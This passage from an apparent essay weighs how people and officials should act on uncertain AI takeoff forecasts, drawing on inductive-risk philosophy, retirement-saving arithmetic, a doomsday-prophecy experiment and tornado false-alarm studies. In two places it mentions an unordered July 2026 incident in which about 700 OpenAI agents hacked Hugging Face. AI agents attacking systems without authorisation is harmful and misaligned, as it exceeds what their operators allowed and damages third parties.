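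Ross and Schroeder describe someone who avoids this error. A friend tells Sarah that the almond butter sandwich is on the right of the fridge, the peanut butter one on the left and the tuna in the middle. When a guest with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah gives her the one on the right. Sarah's nephew could die from eating peanuts, so when he visits she gives him the tuna, which she can recognize by sight. She still thinks the sandwich on the right is probably almond butter, but the tuna is safe for him even if she is wrong.

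Marta may not always have such an option, or be able to afford it. If keeping the question open cost £5 billion, she should plan on no takeoff, because that would be cheaper in expectation. She would still have a credence of 0.10 in takeoff, so telling parliament that the government had ruled it out would be misleading.

The range shifts when the two mistakes have different costs. If a miss would cost £80 billion and a false alarm £20 billion, Marta should keep the question open at any credence in takeoff between about 0.04 and 0.85. She would need to be about 96% sure of no takeoff before planning on it, but only about 85% sure of takeoff. Someone who thinks false alarms are worse would need to be surer of takeoff than of no takeoff.

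### Who should weigh the cost of error

Marta gets her probabilities from advisers, who also know that mistakes would have serious consequences. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether experts should take those consequences into account. They use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid weighing the consequences of being wrong. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be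 that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. *Pragmatic Encroachment* notes that his argument resembles later claims that knowledge depends on practical circumstances.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be strong enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but not for a physician to inoculate a child, so a single verdict can't be right for both. If the scientist gives them a probability instead, each can weigh it against the consequences of their own decision. Similarly, a forecaster who announces that takeoff won't come before 2030 has chosen one threshold for both Marta and Nadia, without knowing what either has to decide.

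Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.90 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.90, and so has still had to decide that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. But he admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. He also admitted that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations without giving their probabilities.

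Even if Rudner is right that a probability involves a judgement, reporting a slightly wrong probability usually does less harm than giving a verdict. Suppose the evidence supports 0.70 and the forecaster reports 0.75. By the earlier formula for evenly spread thresholds, people who act on that figure lose an average of 0.05²/2, or about 0.1% of the amount at stake. If the forecaster instead says that the event will happen, and people treat it as certain, they lose an average of 0.30²/2, or 4.5%, 36 times as much.

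Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived Rudner's argument by looking at decisions scientists make before they have a result to report. Her main example is research on whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer at low doses. In one study, researchers gave groups of 50 female rats different doses. The higher doses produced significantly more liver tumours, while the lowest didn't. Low doses may be safe, but a group of 50 is too small to reveal a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions.

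Scientists have to choose how to interpret their evidence, and the choice affects the law. Countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose set their limits about a hundred times higher than countries that didn't. The higher limits left people unprotected if that assumption was wrong, and the lower limits were needlessly strict if it was right. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh these consequences themselves, since officials often never see the choices that went into a result. But she also insists that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it.

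AI forecasts depend on similar choices. For example, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up varied widely with the analysis. A forecaster who feared a miss could use the highest figure, and one who feared a false alarm could use the lowest. Readers who saw only the resulting date would not know that it already included a safety margin, so they might add their own and count the harm from an error twice.

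Where several analyses are reasonable, it seems better to publish the results of each. Jeffrey's argument then applies to the choice of method as well, because readers can see how much the results depend on it and judge for themselves how bad each mistake would be. METR's range made this possible for its estimate of progress. Douglas's argument is strongest where forecasters can't show every alternative, such as when they decide which dangers to study or when to stop looking for errors. In those cases they have to weigh how bad each mistake would be, and they should say which one they tried harder to avoid. Rudner similarly thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements.

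Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. If Marta's office wants every risk marked "likely" or "unlikely", an adviser with a credence near the boundary must decide which error would be worse. A forecast that defines the event and gives probabilities for several dates leaves fewer such judgements to the adviser. It also serves more readers, because each can compare it with their own threshold for action. Lifland and colleagues' November range for the automation of white-collar work, 35% to 65%, is enough for a reader who would act at 20%, but a reader whose threshold is 50% can see that it doesn't settle the decision.

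### Planning on a forecast one doubts

Nadia can run her office on the assumption that she will still be in business in 2029, whether or not she believes it. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman give the best-known accounts of this kind of acceptance. For Cohen, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. Bratman adds that people can accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. Someone planning building work might assume that every cost will be at the top of the builder's estimate, to be sure of having enough money, but use the most likely figure when betting on the final bill.

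In an example Jeffrey takes from Plato, Meno argues that inquiry can't lead to knowledge. Socrates isn't certain that Meno is wrong, but replies that people will be better and braver if they inquire anyway. Jeffrey calculates, "for amusement", that if knowledge is valuable enough, inquiry can be worth the effort even when the chance of success is one in a thousand. Socrates can therefore inquire without believing that he will succeed, even though inquiry would be pointless if success were impossible.

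Ruth works in a small AI safety team whose members all have a credence of 0.2 in a rapid takeoff by the end of 2028. They choose their research as if the takeoff will happen by then, because they think their work would make the most difference if it did. They put off a four-year study and begin three projects that they can finish within a year. But they still pay into their pensions, and when a journalist asks Ruth about takeoff, she says there is about a one-in-five chance. This is consistent, because they have accepted a short timeline only for choosing research projects and use their credence for everything else.

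Ross and Schroeder show why acceptance must be distinguished from belief in their criticism of the philosopher Keith Frankish, who explains belief as a policy of using a claim as a premise. They argue that, on his theory, a person could rationally believe a claim while certain it is false, since there can still be good reasons to adopt such a policy. That would be odd for belief but is normal for acceptance, as in a fire drill, where people act as if there is a fire even though they know there isn't.

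### When assumptions pile up

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", that AI would very probably destroy humanity. He worried that people facing these odds would stop thinking clearly and build their plans on "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that made the situation easier to bear. He urged them to go on "mentally living in the world you think is reality".

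Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the warning but rejects the slogan "die with dignity". Ladish compares the situation to a card game. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win and play as if one of them will come, while knowing that it probably won't. To distinguish this from relying on comfortable improbabilities, Ladish asks whether the assumption has to come true for any plan to succeed.

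Some of the comments on Ladish's post are more worried. One commenter summarizes Yudkowsky's point as that people assume they are in a world where their plan could work, and after doing this a couple of times they are living in a fantasy. The commenter remembers him saying that a person can get away with it about once. Another comment points out that card players know what is in the deck, but people working on AI don't know all the ways they might succeed. They may also tacitly assume that nobody else will find a better approach.

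A little arithmetic shows how quickly the assumptions add up. Ruth's team has accepted that takeoff will come by the end of 2028, which has a probability of 0.2. Suppose that one of its projects also depends on a particular company being in the lead, which has a probability of 0.4 if takeoff comes by then. The company must then let outsiders study its models, with a probability of 0.3, and the team's method must work on them, with a probability of 0.5. The chance that all four assumptions hold is

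0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.012,

or about one in eighty. The project might still be worth doing if success would be valuable enough. But if the team remembers only the last assumption, it will think the project has an even chance.

People who expect long timelines can make the same mistake. A university planning a new degree might assume that there will be no takeoff for ten years, that employers will still hire its graduates for junior work, and that what it teaches in the first year will still be useful in the fourth. Each assumption may seem too ordinary to write down. If each has a probability of 0.7, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 0.34.

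People easily forget that they only assumed something. Ross and Schroeder think belief is a disposition to treat a claim as true automatically. If so, years of treating an assumption as true in meetings could plausibly create that disposition without any new evidence. New colleagues are especially at risk of taking the assumption for settled fact, because they see everyone planning for 2028 and may never have heard the figure of 0.2.

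Ruth's team can guard against this by listing its assumptions at the top of the plan, each with its probability if the ones above it are true, and multiplying these to get the probability that all the assumptions are true. The team should also state which decisions the assumptions apply to and when it will review the assumptions. Someone from outside should read the plan too, since the team can't list an assumption it hasn't noticed.

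The team should also check its credences separately. Every few months, before anyone discusses the plan, each member could privately write down the chance of takeoff by the end of 2028 and the odds at which they would bet on it. If the average chance has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, they should ask one another what changed their minds. It might be new evidence, such as METR's findings. If nobody can name any, they have probably just become used to the plan and should go back to 0.2.

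## What a timeline belief costs the person who holds it

Ruth's team plans its research as if takeoff will come by the end of 2028, but its members still pay into their pensions. Nate Soares, who wrote *Dark Arts of Rationality* and is now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, as Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

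Someone who stops saving for retirement because of his timeline belief will have less to live on when he is old if the belief is wrong. That cost comes from his choice to stop saving, and he could start again without giving up the belief. Other costs, such as dread or a loss of interest in work, come from the state of mind itself. People can suffer these without changing any of their plans, and even if the forecast is right. For example, someone who lay awake through 2025 worrying about fast progress still lost sleep, even though fast progress came.

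### Choices that are hard to undo

A person can start saving again at any time, but catching up is expensive. Suppose Nadia stops paying £3,000 a year into her pension for ten years, then starts again with twenty years left before she retires. If the money would have earned 4% a year after inflation, her pension is £36,000 short when she restarts. She has had £30,000 to spend, but to make up the shortfall by retirement she must pay in an extra £2,650 a year, which nearly doubles her payments.

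Saving can make sense even when the chance of catastrophe is high. If Nadia thinks she has a 45% chance of living to spend the money, each pound she saves must grow to £2.22 to be worth as much, on average, as a pound spent today. At 4% a year, that takes about twenty years. If she would otherwise be poor in old age, a pound will also matter more to her then than it does now.

Changing jobs or courses can be hard to reverse. A young programmer who leaves a job can probably find another, but someone of fifty who gives up a secure post may not. A student who switches subjects loses little by switching back in the first term, but would have to pay for a second degree after graduating. Decisions about children are the hardest to undo. Someone who waits two years because of a forecast might never have a child if they are 41, though the same wait may make little difference at 28.

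People with long timelines also make choices they can't take back. They may spend years training for work that AI then takes over, or put off a long trip until a retirement that looks nothing like the one they planned.

### Beliefs that are pleasant or painful in themselves

Levinstein's account of why accuracy is useful assumed that holding a belief is neither pleasant nor painful. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, drop that assumption. In their economic model, people get some of their present happiness from what they expect later, so optimism makes them feel better. But they also act on their optimism, so they make worse decisions. For example, people who enjoy expecting to be rich will also save too little. Brunnermeier and Parker work out which beliefs would give such people the greatest well-being on average over their lives.

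They find that a little optimism typically pays, because a small error brings noticeable comfort but hardly affects any decisions. Nadia's figures show how this works. In the earlier example, lowering her credence from 0.30 to 0.15 brought her better sleep worth £2,000, and she faced twenty decisions with £5,000 at stake in each. Suppose the comfort grows evenly, at about £133 for each percentage point. If she lowers her credence by ε, her net gain is

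bε − nLε²/2,

where b is the comfort per unit of credence (£13,333), n is the number of decisions and L is the loss at stake in each. The first percentage point brings £133 of comfort and costs her £5 in worse decisions. The fifteenth brings the same comfort but costs £145. The best reduction is b/(nL), or about 13 points. If she faced a hundred such decisions, it would be less than 3 points.

In the model, people are therefore more accurate when errors harm them more. Brunnermeier and Parker give weather forecasters and the people who set published betting odds as examples of accurate professionals. They treat bias as automatic and unconscious, and they don't advise anyone to adopt one. The people in their model can't work out the true probabilities from their own beliefs.

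Someone who prefers not to look at AI forecasts should therefore be suspicious of the credence she already has. It may have drifted towards whatever she finds comfortable, especially if she thinks little depends on it. For many people that would be a long timeline, but an investor in AI companies or a patient hoping AI will find a cure might drift towards a short one.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found a bias of this kind in five experiments with 1,714 participants. They asked participants to identify patterns, some of which meant they might get an electric shock or lose money. Participants were less likely to identify those patterns correctly, particularly when the evidence was ambiguous. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced the bias only under some conditions, so high stakes may correct it less reliably than Brunnermeier and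 Parker's model suggests.

### Choosing not to look

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on people who decline information they could have. It counts this as active avoidance only if people know the information exists and would avoid it even if getting it took no money or time. Someone who has never heard of AI timeline forecasts isn't avoiding them, and neither is someone too busy to read a long one.

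Many people avoid information in this sense. Investors check their portfolios less when the market is down. In one experiment, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of herpes virus, and 16% did so for a type most of them considered more serious. Among people at high risk of HIV who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, and about a quarter of those said they were afraid of it.

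Golman and colleagues don't think this is always a mistake. They count the pleasure or pain of a belief as a legitimate part of a person's welfare, and think that someone at risk of a genetic disease may live happily for years without knowing. Good's theorem about free evidence leaves out how the evidence feels. The realistic report described earlier was worth £300 to Nadia. If reading it would cause her more than £300 worth of misery, she does better not to read it. The report that would leave her buying the break clause either way has no value for her decision, so she does better not to read it if it would cause her any distress.

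But avoidance can also harm other people. Someone who doesn't collect an HIV result may infect a partner, and if Nadia ignores AI forecasts, she may give her daughter bad career advice. Golman and colleagues add that the people who would benefit most from feedback are often the most likely to avoid it. Nadia could ask a friend to follow the news for her and tell her only when it should change something she is about to do.

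People can also avoid information while appearing to seek it. In one experiment, participants listening to speeches through static could press a button to reduce it. Smokers pressed it more eagerly for a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than for one affirming it. Someone who opens every new AI forecast but studies only the criticisms, or only the alarming parts, is doing much the same. This seems worse than not looking at all, because people who don't look know that they are uninformed.

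### Five dollars before doomsday

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everyone else would face five months of catastrophe before the world ended. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the date. Journalists reported that followers were emptying their bank accounts and closing businesses. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested how sincere such followers were by offering them money.

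In the two weeks before the predicted date, the researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible meetings and another outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but believe that nobody can know the date. A bag held fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and participants circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks, after the predicted date, than $5 immediately. Coin tosses decided whether the choice would count. If it did, the researchers drew a ball and wrote a post-dated cheque for that amount, or a cheque for $5 if the participant hadn't circled it. Nobody could gain by misstating the smallest amount they would accept, because the draw set the payment.

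Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 preferred $5 now to any later amount below $500, and the other would wait for $200. The median amount for which the 29 Adventists would wait was $7, so the followers' choices don't seem to come from ordinary impatience, confusion about the task or distrust of the cheques.

The Adventists' $7 also gives a way to estimate the followers' credence. If a follower was equally patient and had a credence of b that the world would end, the smallest later amount worth accepting was

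$7/(1 − b).

That amount is $14 at a credence of 0.50 and $70 at 0.90. It reaches $500 only at 0.986, so most of the followers must have been at least that sure. The researchers also varied the chance that the choice would count, from 6% to 50%. The average cost of refusing to wait rose with that chance, from about $5 to about $37, but the followers' choices didn't change significantly.

The study was small, and $500 was the most the researchers could offer. About half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some who refused thought participating resembled gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the experiment probably missed some of the strictest believers.

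After the date passed, the researchers studied 1,538 messages from a forum for believers. Two hours after the predicted moment, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the event would happen at midnight in Jerusalem. When that time passed too, someone pointed out that the moderator had forgotten daylight saving time. New predictions continued until 23 May, when Camping declared that a spiritual judgement had taken place.

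The experiment shows that people will give up real money because of a belief about when something will happen, even in private. Stopping pension payments is a similar choice between money now and money later. But the followers' main error was being certain. Max, with his credence of 0.90, would have accepted $70 on the same terms, and anyone who would accept some amount has a reason to keep some savings.

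Camping worked out his date from numbers in the Bible, and its failure is no evidence about AI. AI forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and rely on measurements that could prove them wrong. The forum only ever moved its date later, by hours at a time, and only because the last one had passed, whereas the AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions and given reasons. Camping's followers may also have thought believing would help save them, which would have given them a motive to avoid doubt. A forecaster who postpones a date resembles them only if the sole reason for the new date is that the old one passed.

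### What people say they have changed

Some of the best evidence about personal choices comes from students. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, a survey of 3,801 American students in October 2025, 16% said they had already changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact. Among bachelor's students, 42% had thought at least a fair amount about changing. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), the figure was 70% among technology students and 54% among humanities students.

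Gallup recruited respondents from an opt-in online panel, so the percentages may not hold for all students. People can also be mistaken about why they changed their plans. The survey also doesn't show how soon the students expected AI to affect their careers, and some may have been reacting to job losses that had already happened.

People who ignored AI when they chose a career may also have been harmed. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports that between 2022 and 2025 employment fell by 16% in relative terms for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and clerical work, while it held steady for experienced workers. A student who chose programming in 2021 because AI that could write software seemed decades away may be among those who couldn't find work, though the figures don't prove that AI was the cause.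 Losses like this are easy to overlook because the student did nothing unusual.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that most of the 1,026 Swedes who answered a 2024 survey thought transformative AI unlikely, and warns that this view could leave people under-prepared. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and the survey covered what they expected, not what they did about it.

The evidence on saving is more anecdotal. In November 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong asked other readers, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026). Both people who replied argued for keeping savings. One pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still has a 20% chance of living longer, and needs a plan for the rest of that life.

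Even people who were certain of a short timeline wouldn't know from that alone whether to save less. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), wealth determines who controls AI labour, so households that expect transformative AI save more to compete for that labour. *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* (Varghese, 2026) discusses Elon Musk's opposite expectation, that machines will make things so cheap that people will need far less money.

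*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Valentine, lists things the writer hears from people worried about AI, including the question of whether it is ethical to have children now. The list doesn't show how many people act on that worry. Fears about the environment offer a rough comparison. In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, Cohen (2026) used a Pew Research Center survey of adults without children and found that most of their reasons were personal preferences, such as not wanting children.

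Polls show widespread worry about AI, but they provide little evidence of how much distress it causes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but a person can report that concern without being distressed by it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed at about 45% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same progress in AI, so something besides the evidence must affect how much people worry.

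In Rainie and Anderson's survey of American adults (*Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026), 46% were not confident that people would keep their sense of motivation and purpose as AI advances, and 15% were confident. Those answers are predictions about other people, so they don't show that the respondents had lost motivation themselves.

The comments on Valentine's post describe varied experiences. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen again. One commenter had decided to work less intensely because of burnout, while another expected to work about as hard whether the timeline shortened by five years or lengthened by fifteen.

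### A date for reconsidering

To limit these costs, Valentine proposes in a post that people who focus on AI doom stop and seriously reconsider if the situation in January 2028 still feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance, while still calm, to sell a share if its price falls to a set level.

The post suggests that some of the dread comes from old emotional pain that people project onto a real problem. If so, the danger would seem to keep growing whatever happened in the world. Valentine also argues that the AI risk community has spent two decades trying to frighten people into action. Alarm makes sense when a house is on fire, but when a danger unfolds over decades, alarm only exhausts people and leaves them still in danger. Valentine would like people to agree on a future they want, not only on one they fear.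 He accepts that the danger may be real and doesn't ask anyone to stop working on it before 2028.

Several commenters thought 2028 was too early. One said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against their views. Another pointed out that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but only weak evidence about how dangerous it will be. A third thought the proposal should be reversed, so that people relax more now and work harder as the end gets near, except for those who believe it is less than two years away.

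Valentine predicted that by 2028 people would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but AGI was still just around the corner. This looked perceptive at the start of 2026, when the AI Futures Project had just moved its dates later. By November the project had moved them much earlier, and most of the forecasts Todd reviewed had proved too slow. Valentine had suggested that if distress was distorting forecasts, AI should keep taking longer than the consensus expected, though this would be a slow and noisy test. So far, the results have mostly gone the other way. The dread may still have been unhealthy, since people can make themselves ill with worry even if their forecasts are right.

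January 2028 is also unlikely to feel like mid-2025, given the events of 2026. AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and in July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Valentine's condition may therefore never be met, even if takeoff is still far away in 2028.

The complaint that 2028 is too early is also somewhat weaker now, because Lifland and colleagues' November dates fall in 2027, which makes January 2028 a reasonable time to check their forecast. A check then would still reveal little about a forecast centred on 2035. The advice to relax now and work harder later doesn't help people who accept the November dates, because many of them may fall under its exception. The point about danger still holds, since AI that arrives late could be just as harmful.

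A review date would work better with a condition people can check. Someone who has stopped saving could promise to start again if no AI company has automated its coding by January 2028. Sceptics could make similar promises. A student who thought in 2025 that AI was decades from doing original research might have agreed to rethink their career plan if AI helped solve a Millennium Prize problem. They would have had to do so in November 2026.

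## Lost credibility after a false alarm

Someone who quietly stops paying into a pension because of a forecast bears most of the cost if the forecast is wrong. If Ruth warns on the radio that takeoff could come by the end of 2028, and it doesn't, she may also lose some of her listeners' trust. Fewer of them will then act on the next warning from her or anyone else in AI safety, and that warning may be right. Researchers who study disaster warnings call this the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect.

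Ruth's private credence does no such damage. She can keep it at 0.2 and still decide that a public warning isn't worth the trust she might lose, just as forecasters in Roulston and Smith's model do best to hold back their weaker warnings. But silence can mislead people too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. His post appears in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026); cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Coxon's fears are unfounded. If Coxon is right about his colleagues, anyone who relies on their public statements will underestimate how worried they are.

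### When a warning counts as false

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers run out, see no wolf, and decide that the boy's probabilities are wrong and that he is an alarmist. But if his estimates are good, there should be no wolf in nineteen out of twenty such alarms. If he had said there was a wolf, finding none would have proved him wrong.

People who compare AI warnings with earlier prophecies of doom often overlook how confident the earlier predictions were. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that H. G. Wells thought the end of life "cannot be evaded", and that in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Both predictions failed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance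 of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will be the outcome he thought more likely, so it should count only slightly against him. His reputation can only fall on this forecast, because nobody will be left to credit him if the catastrophe happens. It therefore makes sense to judge him mainly on his other forecasts.

Listeners sometimes mistake a possibility for a prediction. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Marcus replied in his headline that it is not "going to". In 2031, many people may remember Coxon's warning as a failed prediction.

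In early 2025 an AI safety writer asked on social media for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that qualified. Some replies cited calls for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless. The search was informal, and most of the people who saw the request probably shared the writer's views. The best-known open letters gave no date for a catastrophe, and a warning without a date can't be proved false, though it also can't earn its author much credit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would take five to twenty years, a forecast that can't be proved false before 2043.

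### Too much attention, too early

Some people who take the danger of AI seriously also worry about lost credibility. In 2023, when prominent scientists, company heads and politicians had begun to talk about extinction, a researcher on AI risk told colleagues that this success might have come too soon. The researcher thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty. If so, by 2028 people would have seen useful products and some everyday harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. The real danger might be just beginning then, and leaders who had been embarrassed once would be harder to persuade.

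The researcher didn't think it had been wrong to raise the alarm, but advised saying openly that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive and that it may well be more than a decade away, explaining why work has to start anyway, and planning for politicians' embarrassment. One reader replied that even if transformative AI took another twenty or thirty years, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings foolish. The researcher called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader doubted the argument, because people who benefit from impressive AI may conclude that it is harmless.

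So far the first reader has been closer to the truth. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and in July 2026 it caused a serious security breach through an attack that nobody had ordered. But it isn't 2028 yet, and the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could still fail. Far more people are listening now than in 2023, so far more could remember the failure.

### Ninety-nine false alarms

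Another AI safety researcher thinks people are much too afraid of crying wolf. If losing the flock would be a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth raising to stop one attack. The boy in the fable deserved his reputation because he lied. When someone honestly warns of unlikely disasters, those disasters usually won't happen, and if a single false alarm brings disgrace, people will keep quiet until the danger is obvious. This researcher would rather judge people who give warnings on long records of scored predictions.

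The arithmetic is right if the villagers always respond. A hundred alarms cost 100 units of effort, and the one real alarm saves a flock worth 100. Now suppose that each false alarm reduces the response to the next, so that a share r of it remains. After n false alarms, only rⁿ of the original response is left for the wolf, and the village saves that share of its flock. The alarms have also become cheaper, since fewer people turn out. The whole series breaks even if

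100rⁿ ≥ 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ.

| Response lost with each false alarm | Most false alarms that one real wolf can justify | Lowest probability that justifies an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 68 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 34 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 22 | 9.9% |
| 20% | 13 | 17.4% |

Breaking even is a low standard, since a village that reaches the limit has gained nothing from having a lookout. The last column uses a stricter standard, on the assumption that the villagers still trust the boy fully and a wolf is certain to come later. Responding to that wolf will be worth 100 − 1 = 99 units, so a false alarm today that reduces the response by 5% loses 4.95 units on top of the wasted effort. With this extra loss as F, the earlier threshold rule gives (1 + 4.95)/(100 + 4.95), or 5.7%. At that threshold, the boy's weakest alarms would be false about seventeen times for every real wolf.

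Raising the stakes doesn't remove the problem, because a more valuable flock also makes the later warning more valuable. If each false alarm reduces the response to later warnings by 10%, the threshold for warning stays above 9% however much the flock is worth. This assumes there will be a later warning. If today's wolf might be the only one, or if it would leave no village to warn, the boy has much less reason to save his credibility.

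In Roulston and Smith's model, the villagers' response depends on the boy's threshold for warning, and the best threshold is higher. With the same ratio of 1 to 100 and villagers who are mildly intolerant of false alarms, it is best for the boy to warn only when the probability of a wolf is above about 30%. The villagers then heed about 79% of his warnings, compared with 40% if he warns at anything above 1%, and the village's average cost falls by more than half. The saving is less than 5% if strong evidence of a wolf is rare and the villagers are very intolerant.

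The claim that one false alarm should bring disgrace is wrong under all these assumptions. Ninety-nine false alarms is too many if trust falls at all, but how far the permitted number drops depends on how people respond.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In each warning, the National Weather Service names an area and a period and tells people there to take shelter. It gives no probability, and it counts the warning as false if no tornado touches down in that area during that period. An area's false-alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that were false.

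Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado). After allowing for other influences, they found that areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. They inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings, but did not observe how people responded.

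For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents within about a month of 17 weather events. They estimated that where a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. But residents seemed not to notice the false alarms. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50%, and a resident's own rating didn't predict what they did. These findings are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that people notice false alarms and stop trusting the forecaster. Only 11% of the households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

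A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in an online survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Neither their county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by 0.8% for each percentage point in the perceived false-alarm ratio. After a false alarm, 44% expected to be more critical of future warnings, but 58% expected to be more likely to listen and follow directions. These are self-reports, so people may have overstated how well they responded or would respond.

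People in places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that these studies can't detect. An experiment avoids that problem by assigning the false alarms at random. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes one in which people in Britain played ten imaginary seasons and decided each time how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some received forecasts in which about 57% of warnings were false, compared with 28% for a control group. Those who had seen more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. But the effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast, and even after many false alarms people paid more when that probability was higher.

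These studies suggest that the false-alarm effect is real but much weaker than in the fable. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys each had about eleven false alarms over five years. If each alarm had cut the remaining response by 10%, less than a third would have been left, and people in counties with more warnings should have been much less likely to act. So for tornadoes, the top rows of the table look more realistic than the bottom ones.

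Even a weak effect can matter when lives are at stake. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, which means fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons sees merit in this, but his 2009 study with Sutter supports it less clearly. The study found that longer notice saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, so forecasters couldn't expect to save more lives by trading one for the other.

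False alarms could damage credibility more for AI warnings than for tornado warnings. Real tornadoes regularly remind people why the warnings exist, and the Weather Service doesn't sell what it warns about, as AI companies do. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that came to nothing, while 35% described one issued without good cause, and some of the second group mentioned lies. People may be quicker to suspect a motive when an AI company's employee warns them about AI.

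Stating a probability may reduce the damage a false alarm does to trust. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found this effect. Some campaigners reply that hedging every message makes urgent political action very hard to get, and that they are willing to accept the damage to their reputations. But the participants in the experiment did respond to probabilities, and a campaigner who thinks the chance is 90% can say so without claiming certainty.

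### Whether AI warners have lost their audience

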